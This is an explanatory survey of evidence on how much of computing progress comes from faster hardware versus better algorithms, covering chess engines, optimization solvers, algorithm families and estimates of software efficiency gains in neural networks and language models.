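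Testing an old program on a new machine proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so Rebel was clearly weaker, but the size of the gap could not be measured. Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over those years, a good desktop processor had become only 8 times as fast at running Stockfish, which raised the older version's rating by 189 Elo points.

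Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress. He divided the 189 points by the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's games against itself. But both gaps seem to compare the programs on equal hardware. If so, they measure only the software gain, and adding the hardware gain to the total lowers hardware's share to between 23 and 33%. If progress is counted in doublings of compute instead, software contributed five and hardware three, so hardware's share is 38%. All the games lasted at most 30 seconds, and the balance could differ in slower play.

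| Task | Period | Faster machines | Better programs | Hardware's share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear program (PCAST) | 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 39% |
| Linear programs (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 48% |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 43% |
| Chess (Hippke) | 2013–2021 | 8× | 32× | 38% |

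Lanier's broad claim that software doesn't improve is false for these tasks. Wirth's narrower complaint may well be right, since people who write text editors mostly don't compete on speed the way people who write solvers and chess programs do.

### How typical these fields are

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records for SAT, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear programming) and machine learning. She estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware would account for between half and two-thirds of the total. These fields are unlikely to be typical, because someone has measured progress in them.

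The evidence behind that range is uneven. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of it from hardware, though Grace calls the estimates of hardware's effect very noisy. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, again with about half from hardware. Hardware also accounted for about half of the progress in the physics simulations, but these were selected in retrospect because their software had improved. In factoring, the record grew by 5.5 digits a year while the computing power behind it grew ten-thousandfold, and Grace couldn't tell how much of that power came from better hardware.

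SAT solvers give some idea of how much the choice of problems affects estimates of progress. Solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. Surveys that picked their problems in hindsight found much faster progress. Grace suggests treating many of the estimates as optimistic for this reason.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that PCAST drew a conclusion about many fields from linear solvers alone. To avoid such selection, they went through 57 textbooks and listed every problem the textbook authors considered important. This gave 113 "families" of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. For each family, they traced how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*.

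This growth determines how much a better algorithm helps. Suppose a new method takes *n* × log₂ *n* steps where the old one took *n*². It needs about 100 times fewer steps for a list of 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a list of a million, so users with longer lists gain much more from the same discovery.

Sherry and Thompson compared the improvement in each family with the average growth in chip performance between 1978 and 2017:

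| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families barely improved at any size. Some of these may have had a perfect algorithm from the start, so a lack of progress doesn't always mean that researchers failed. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone found a practical method for a problem that no computer could feasibly solve before. The median family would improve faster than hardware only for problems with more than a trillion items.

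A user with a small problem has therefore usually gained more from chips. Even for large problems, gains from better algorithms come irregularly. The "maximum subarray" problem is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Researchers cut the work from *n*³ steps to *n* steps between 1977 and 1982, and nobody has improved on that since, while chips got steadily better over the whole period.

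The survey covers only algorithms guaranteed to give an exact answer, and counts only reductions in the total number of steps they take in the worst case. It leaves out shortcuts that usually work, better use of parallel hardware, and approximate methods. It therefore excludes much of the progress in chess and optimization and all of the progress in neural networks, which need separate estimates.

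### Hardware overhang

AI forecasters say there is a *hardware overhang* when computers are already powerful enough to run a program that nobody has written yet. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. It was smaller on the very slow machines of the 1980s, where no program could do much, and he guessed that future improvements wouldn't raise it above a factor of 1,000.

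Optimization had a different kind of overhang, because researchers had already published the ideas that solvers lacked. According to Bixby, commercial solvers had made almost no use of thirty years of theory until 1998, when the CPLEX developers set out to include as much of it as possible. The resulting version was ten times as fast as the previous one.

Many critics of hardware-based forecasts think software will take much longer to develop than chips. In "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that this delay would make the transition to human-level AI later but more sudden, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. If hardware were the bottleneck, the first human-level program would need an enormously expensive computer, and its use would spread only as prices fell. If software were the bottleneck, computers would be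 cheap by the time the program existed, and this overhang would let its owners immediately run many copies or run it very fast.

How sudden the change would be depends on how fast the price of computing falls. If prices fell tenfold every four years, as they used to, the same budget would pay for about 300 times as many copies of the program after a ten-year delay. If computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year, as it has recently, the budget would pay for only about 20 to 54 times as many.

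How suddenly an overhang is used up also depends on whether the last missing piece of software arrives all at once. Grace found that progress in her six fields was mostly incremental, and chess programs improved for decades without a leap past the best humans. A field that improves this way uses up its overhang gradually. Sherry and Thompson instead found large, infrequent jumps. The two findings are compatible, since a chess program or a commercial solver combines hundreds of techniques, and one discovery rarely changes the whole by much. Human-level AI would probably be closer to the chess program in this respect, though the tenfold gain in CPLEX shows that even a mature product can improve suddenly.

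Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play at 3,000 Elo on a 1990s processor. Larger networks might not fit into the memory of old machines. If advanced AI needs specialised chips, a stock of older computers adds little to the overhang. But Hippke also notes that training a network takes far more compute than running it. A company that has just trained a model can therefore run many copies of it, even if no software breakthrough was overdue.

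### Dividing the gains without explaining them

All these experiments run an existing program on a different machine, so they can show how well Stockfish would have played on 1994 hardware, but not whether anyone could have written it in 1994.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for chess experiments that would separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. One match would measure how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one on the old program's hardware. The other would measure how much compute the old program needs to beat the new one on modern hardware. In his hypothetical example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware's compute, a 100-fold gain, but the old program would need 10,000 times the new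 hardware's compute to catch up. The difference between the two figures would come from adapting to larger machines. Hippke's tests used different programs and years in each direction, so they can't supply this comparison.

Christiano also warned that some of the knowledge in a chess program comes from computers. Programmers can tune a program by having it play huge numbers of games, and they can work out endgames in advance by brute force. Stockfish has used a small neural network to judge positions since version 12, so part of the 32-fold gain that Hippke credited to software may have taken a lot of compute to produce.

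The history of optimization contains evidence for and against the idea that faster hardware causes algorithms to improve. Bixby writes that the IBM 360 computers of the 1970s let researchers try ideas that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. The timing also fits, since he dates the end of major improvements in linear programming algorithms to 2004, just when clock rates stalled. If hardware drives the search for better algorithms, that could also explain why gains from hardware and algorithms are so often similar in size.

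But mixed-integer solvers kept improving after 2004. Gurobi's 16-fold gain came between 2009 and 2012, years after clock rates had stalled. The extra cores on newer chips helped solvers explore more branches at once, and developers also found ways to reduce the number of branches that solvers had to explore. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms in their field no longer reinforce each other as they once did.

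## Estimating software progress in neural networks from released models

Researchers could swap old and new chess programs between machines because an old program costs almost nothing to run. A similar experiment for neural networks would mean training a very large model with ten-year-old methods, and nobody wants to pay for a model that is obsolete from the start. Most estimates therefore come from models that developers have already released. A researcher needs three facts about each model: its release date, its score on some test, and the compute used to train it. Developers often keep the training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

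### Following the cheapest model

The simpler of the two usual methods tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then keeps each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. On a logarithmic scale, the compute of these models should decline in a roughly straight line over the years, and the slope of that line is the rate of software progress.

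In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI applied this method to image recognition. The baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in a collection called ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later designs and measured how much compute each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

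OpenAI's summary of the work sets this factor of 44 against a factor of 11 from Moore's law, by which it means a doubling of FLOP per dollar every two years. (At Epoch AI's slower rate of 1.35 times a year, hardware would have contributed a factor of 8.) The two factors multiply because they reduce different parts of the same bill:

cost of a training run = FLOP needed × dollars per FLOP

Between 2012 and 2019, better software cut the compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44, and cheaper hardware cut the price of each unit of compute by a factor of 11. Together they reduced the cost of training to that accuracy by a factor of 484. On a log scale, software accounts for 61% of that fall.

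Software looks less dominant when the comparison includes spending. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, while software became 25 times as efficient over the same period. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, and software accounted for about 20% of that increase on a log scale.

The factor of 44 also depends on some small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but was almost as accurate after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for reducing later networks' learning rates, and this alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The rate of progress also differed by task. In translation, a Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

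The method also can't measure breakthroughs, because its baseline is the first model to reach the score. The factor of 44 therefore leaves out whatever AlexNet improved over earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such breakthroughs make up most of algorithmic progress.

### Fitting one formula to many models

The estimate also depends on which score the models must reach. An early design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better software seems to add little. If the score is very hard to reach, the early design might need almost unlimited compute, and software seems to explain all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the choice of score could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten.

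Erdil and Besiroglu used a second method, which doesn't require a fixed score. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, amount of training data and year of release. If two models had equal compute and data but the later one is more accurate, they attribute the difference to better software. For ImageNet, they found that better software halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

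They also estimated how much of the improvement from one well-known model to another came from algorithms and how much from compute. Since the answer depends on which is improved first, they averaged over every possible order, using a game theory technique called Shapley values. In most cases, algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a nearly threefold gain each year. If that pace held from 2014 to 2023, better software had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues treat the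 22,000 figure with caution, because no model in their data matched an older one with even 10,000 times less compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for gains of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at about 3 times a year but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64 times.

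The interval is so wide partly because developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time. Hardly anyone trained an old design with a huge budget, so the data contain few cases that separate the two effects.

### An equation for capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them by comparing models that shared the same software. First they needed a measure that would last, since models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions). They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, on which the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. Then they assumed a simple relationship:

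capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit a model gets from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its software, meaning the part of its score that compute doesn't explain.

They estimated *k* from three families of Meta models: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family contains four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so compute should explain most of the differences in their scores. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute raises the score by 0.39 points. They used this *k* to calculate *b* for every other model. Among the best models of their time, *b* rose by about 0.30 points a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have taken about six times as much compute, so software progress was about sixfold a year.

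The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The rate is 4 times a year with the *k* from Llama 2 and 20 times a year with the *k* from Llama 3.1. The authors couldn't explain the difference. Other calculations from the same data range from 2.7 to 20 times a year. The lowest figure comes from estimating *k* across all models at once, which attributes some of the gains from newer software to compute.

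The equation also gives a rough estimate of the contribution from better chips. The best models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so software supplied a little over half of the progress and growth in training compute supplied the rest. Cheaper computing explains only between a sixth and a quarter of that growth. On these figures, better chips directly account for about a tenth of the progress in language models since 2023, or less if the *k* from Llama 3.1 is right. Chips may also have helped researchers find the better software, but this calculation can't measure that effect.

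### Why catching up is faster than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), returned to the simpler method. For each of several capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached it with the least training compute. The median slope was a gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average was about 60 times. Allowing for other evidence, he expected a gain of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

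These are *catch-up* rates, which measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first achieves it. A *frontier* rate measures how much new software improves the results of the largest training runs. Measuring it directly would require scaling up a model built with the old software until it matched one built with the new software. Nobody does this, so frontier rates come from formulas like the one above.

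Catching up is easier because followers know that the goal is reachable and may know how the leader reached it. The first model to reach a score may also have used far more compute than it needed, which makes the next one look like a breakthrough. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month of software progress, the annual gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. One of Scher's lines implies a gain of 30,000 times a year.

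Followers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called *distillation*. The usual figure for the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as equivalent to a larger stock of hardware. This is reasonable for frontier progress but misleading for distillation. A company that has never trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its best model with less compute, but this doesn't give it the better model it could have trained with more hardware. A catch-up rate is therefore probably too high for forecasting how good the best models will be. It is more useful for forecasting how soon others will match what only the leaders have now.

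### Estimates from prices

Training compute is often secret, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses public prices instead. It calculates what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025, counting all the tokens each model used. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and some from sellers cutting their profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, the estimate uses only models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of running these close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall averaged a factor of about 3 a year. Across all models, including those that can't be downloaded, the rate varied widely with the score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Prices fell by a factor of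 31 a year at the highest scores and only 1.7 a year at the lowest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that this factor of 3 agrees with the 2024 estimate for training, and pools the two estimates. The agreement may be partly luck, because training efficiency and running efficiency don't have to improve together. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which uses more compute in training but less when the model runs.

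### The present range

| Source | Fixed result | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on ImageNet | from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | prediction of text | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64 (95%, recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | combined capability score | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
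| Scher | benchmark index, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200 (80%, forecast of 20×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark score, from prices | 2024–2025 | 3× | none given |

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated software progress at around 10x per year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He described the evidence as shoddy and said his estimate might change from day to day.

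He also compared two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer one scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Ho converted this lead into compute using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's conventional models, and got a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or between 32 and about 3,000 times over five years. The comparison avoids much of the statistical modeling, but it involves only two models, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned partly from larger ones.

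All the central estimates of software progress are higher than the rate at which chips improve in price-performance, which is 1.35 to 1.49 times a year. The estimates that cover 2023 to 2025 include the highest in the table, even though chip price-performance grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. Software progress has therefore not simply followed improvements in chips, but it could still depend on the total amount of compute, which grew quickly throughout.

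### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. It apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though it has published neither figure. On the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier. If *k* is 0.168, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its actual compute to match GPT-5's score without better software.

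OpenAI released the two models less than six months apart, but it had made some of that progress earlier. Its o1 model, from December 2024, already scored 2.28. GPT-4.5 answered immediately, while OpenAI had trained o1 and GPT-5 to reason at length first. The comparison therefore mostly measures the switch to reasoning, which shifts some of the compute from training to running the model because each answer takes more tokens.

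If the compute estimates are right, the best models can improve without a larger training run. This is evidence against the strong claim that software would stop improving if hardware did. But OpenAI also needed compute for experiments and for the longer answers, so GPT-5 doesn't show that progress could continue on a fixed supply of chips.

### Objections to the estimates

Anson Ho admits that one of his papers assumed all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

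If the developers with the most money also have the best software, their large models score well because of both compute and software. The formula attributes the whole advantage to compute and so underestimates the effect of software. The opposite happens if small models get into the data mainly when their makers did something clever. The formula then underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates that of software.

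In the worst case that Ho reports, true growth is nine times slower than his estimate. If this refers to the exponential growth rate, a threefold yearly gain shrinks to 13%, and a sixfold one to 22%. Software would then be improving more slowly than chips.

The Llama comparison partly addresses this, because one company trained all the models in each family with the same methods. But the yearly rise in *b* still comes from comparing different developers. Whitfill's own estimate, made with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, is 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40, so he apparently doesn't think the worst case is the most likely.

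*Post-training* is also hard to account for. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, use tools and reason, but they publish little about how much compute this takes. The 2024 study of language models left post-training out, so it misses those gains. Later estimates include some of the gains but not all of the compute, so they overstate software progress. Anson Ho's list of estimates puts the gain from a single post-training technique as equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much compute, and the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics tests.

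Developers may also train their models to do well on benchmarks without making them much more useful. Ho and colleagues (2025) checked for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the first kind, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even if all 0.12 points had built up over just two years, removing them would only lower the estimate from 6 to about 4 times a year. This test would not detect a bias that affects both kinds of benchmark, and neither kind closely resembles ordinary work.

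### Better data or better algorithms

If software became 10 times as efficient each year, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs aren't very different.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes most of the gain to better data, and Ho largely agrees. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, choose the mixture carefully, and have models write new material aimed at the skills they want. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

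Distillation doesn't seem to account for the high estimates. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that software improved 6-fold a year when they left out models known to be distilled, and about 5-fold when they included them. Companies often don't disclose distillation, so the first estimate probably still included some distilled models.

Image recognition is the best evidence that algorithms alone can bring large gains. In Hernandez and Brown's comparison, every network learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so better data can't explain the 44-fold gain. That gain works out to 1.7 times a year, which is faster than the improvement in chips but far below recent estimates for language models. Better data could explain much of the difference. So could a few design changes that become more valuable as models grow, as the retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*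 suggest.

Anson Ho thinks that both explanations matter but that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain. He favors data as the reason models improved over the past year while training compute grew little.

Better data can also depend on hardware. Someone has to train a large model before a smaller one can learn from its answers. When small models score well because they were trained this way, part of the measured software progress comes from reusing the compute that trained the large model. That part would probably slow down if the largest training runs stopped growing.

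## Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Comparing released models doesn't cleanly separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets, so Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried a more direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained old and new designs at small, affordable sizes and measured how much compute each needed. At those sizes, better algorithms brought far smaller gains than the published estimates suggest. The team concluded that most of the estimated progress is available only to developers with very large computers, and that two changes account for nearly all of it.

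If that is right, growth in compute produced much of what the literature counts as software progress.

### A gain that changes with the budget

Researchers usually describe a better algorithm by a single number, its *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 3 means the old method would need three times the compute to match the new one. *On the Origin* replaces this number with a function of compute, f(C). A model trained the new way with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained the old way with C FLOP. If f(10¹⁸) is 10, the new method needs 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old one at 10¹⁸.

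*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, each design traces a roughly straight line that slopes downward, because more compute brings better predictions. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the old design's line and the new design's line.

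If the two lines are parallel, f(C) is constant, and a developer can test the new method on a small model and know how much it will help in the largest run. If the new line is steeper, the new method's advantage grows with compute, so a small test understates its value. If the lines cross, a small test can make the method that is better at large scale look worse.

### Taking a modern model apart

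The MIT team took a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, a method called *ablation*. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters during training gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44. A different activation function, the formula that shapes each unit's output, gave 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

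These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes gives a factor of 3.55, but when the team reversed all four at once, the model lost only a factor of 1.33. For the whole move from a pre-2017 design to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. The old parts suited one another, so putting a single old part into a modern model exaggerates the importance of the part it replaces. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because individual training runs, instead of lines fitted through many runs, give 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole move.

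The team did not test better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Including other researchers' estimates for these raises the total gain at small scale to about 76-fold. In a 2024 study of released models, Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, roughly 290 times as large.

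### LSTMs and Transformers

The team looked for the missing gain in the biggest design change of the period, the move from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer can access every earlier token directly. During training it also processes all positions at once, which suits GPUs. The comparison counts FLOP, so it measures how much each design learns per operation and leaves out the benefit of processing positions in parallel.

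The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. Because text is never fully predictable, no model can reduce its loss to zero. The team subtracted this unavoidable part from each loss and fitted a line to the rest. The remaining loss scaled with compute to the power of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

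An older Transformer recipe, without the four later improvements, had a slope of 0.089. *On the Origin* treats this as practically the same as 0.093 and counts the gains from the improvements as constant across scales. But even that small difference in slope would roughly double the improvements' value between 10¹⁶ FLOP and the budgets of 2023.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent change corrected a rule for splitting a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favored larger models. Under it, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the compute. This is called the Chinchilla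 rule, after the model that DeepMind trained with it. Kaplan's team erred partly because its models were small and it did not count all of their parameters.

The two rules lead to similar models at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching at that scale gains almost nothing. The formula in *On the Origin* gives a gain from switching of 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 times at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

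Nobody needed the correction while models were small. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it may have taken two years to appear for this reason and because finding the mistake required many large, expensive training runs.

### From small experiments to the budgets of 2023

To compare its results with the estimate of 22,000, the MIT team extended its lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That was a typical budget for well-known models in 2023, though far below the largest.

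| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Constant gains, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this reconstructed gain. The total is 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 study, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data and the many techniques the team did not test could each explain part of it. Several commentaries still quote different figures from earlier versions of the paper.

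Epoch AI, for example, read an earlier version as showing that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A 30-fold increase in compute had therefore widened the gap about 4.1 times, which means that the gap grows with compute to the power of about 0.42:

log 4.1 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.42

A budget of 10²³ FLOP is another 3.3 million times larger. Raising that ratio to the power of 0.42 gives a further factor of about 520, which widens the gap to roughly 14,000.

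The slopes in the current version imply a slightly lower power, because 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 is about 0.39. With that power, the same calculation gives a gap of about 9,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Lowering the power by 0.03 therefore removes more than a third of the predicted gain. Both powers describe how the gap grows with the Transformer's compute. The formal definition of f(C) uses the LSTM's compute instead, which gives a power of only 0.28 because the LSTM's budget has to grow faster to match the Transformer's performance.

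Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments in the version it read stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the extrapolation assumes that the lines stay straight for another five powers of ten in compute. In the paper's own checks, if the difference between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller and the lines keep their measured positions at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their estimated 88% share is more reliable than the estimated total of 3,360.

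The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the MIT team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team did give the LSTM a fair chance by tuning both designs' learning rates in the same way and using one LSTM layer, because two did worse at every size. Still, better settings can close gaps that once looked fundamental. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older training rule, was much worse than its successor for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly removed the difference.

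*On the Origin* reports that several earlier studies found that changing the design barely affects the slope, while one on speech recognition found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. Sanderson and colleagues had suggested in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the Transformer's advantage might grow with scale, and estimated it at 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The MIT team's fitted lines give about 50 times if 10¹⁹ FLOP is the LSTM's compute, but over 200 if it is the Transformer's. Sanderson's team also measured gains of only about 1.7 times from individual components, which is consistent with the ablations.

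Mixture of experts may be a third scale-dependent change. The MIT team counted it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which its advantage grows with compute. Their estimates of the gain differ widely, from 7 times at 10²² FLOP to 20 times at only 10²⁰. Other techniques become less useful with scale. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps small runs but stops helping once there is enough compute.

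All these measurements concern how well a model predicts text. Reasoning training, which has improved recent models a great deal, might also work better on larger models, but nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute.

### Progress compared with what?

If an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm a researcher uses as the baseline. *On the Origin* describes a hypothetical developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with the same design but more compute. The efficiency gain over an LSTM of equal performance grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so measured against that baseline there is no progress.

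Byrnes thinks that studies of released models made this mistake. Suppose the gain from switching to Transformers was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, and nobody improved the algorithms in between. On his account, the usual method would still show a tenfold improvement, or almost 40% a year, because developers kept getting more out of one old discovery. He guesses that everything else researchers have done to the core learning algorithm since 2018 adds up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year.

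A commenter on his post doubted that the usual method makes this mistake, because the data since 2018 include models of many sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with equal compute, a statistical fit should find no progress. The objection is reasonable in principle, but as the commenter acknowledged, compute increased so closely with release date that their effects are hard to separate.

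The problem also affects the identity that defines effective compute as software efficiency times compute. Suppose a laboratory keeps its Transformer and increases its compute tenfold. If the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows as compute to the power of 0.39, it rises by a factor of about 2.5, so effective compute rises about 25 times. Software then accounts for 28% of the growth on a log scale, although the laboratory changed only the size of its computer. If the Transformer is the baseline instead, effective compute rises only 10 times, and all of the growth is attributed to hardware.

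If developers multiplied their compute by 4.1 each year, the paper's historical average, this effect alone would look like software progress of about 1.7 times a year. On a log scale, that is about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. A forecaster who applied their rate to a scenario in which compute stops growing would therefore overestimate progress. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought compares a total gain of 21,400 times when compute grows as it did historically with 155 times when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. According to the current version, a decade of better algorithms may have produced a gain of only 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32 times that the paper attributes to Moore's law over the same period, assuming a doubling every two years.

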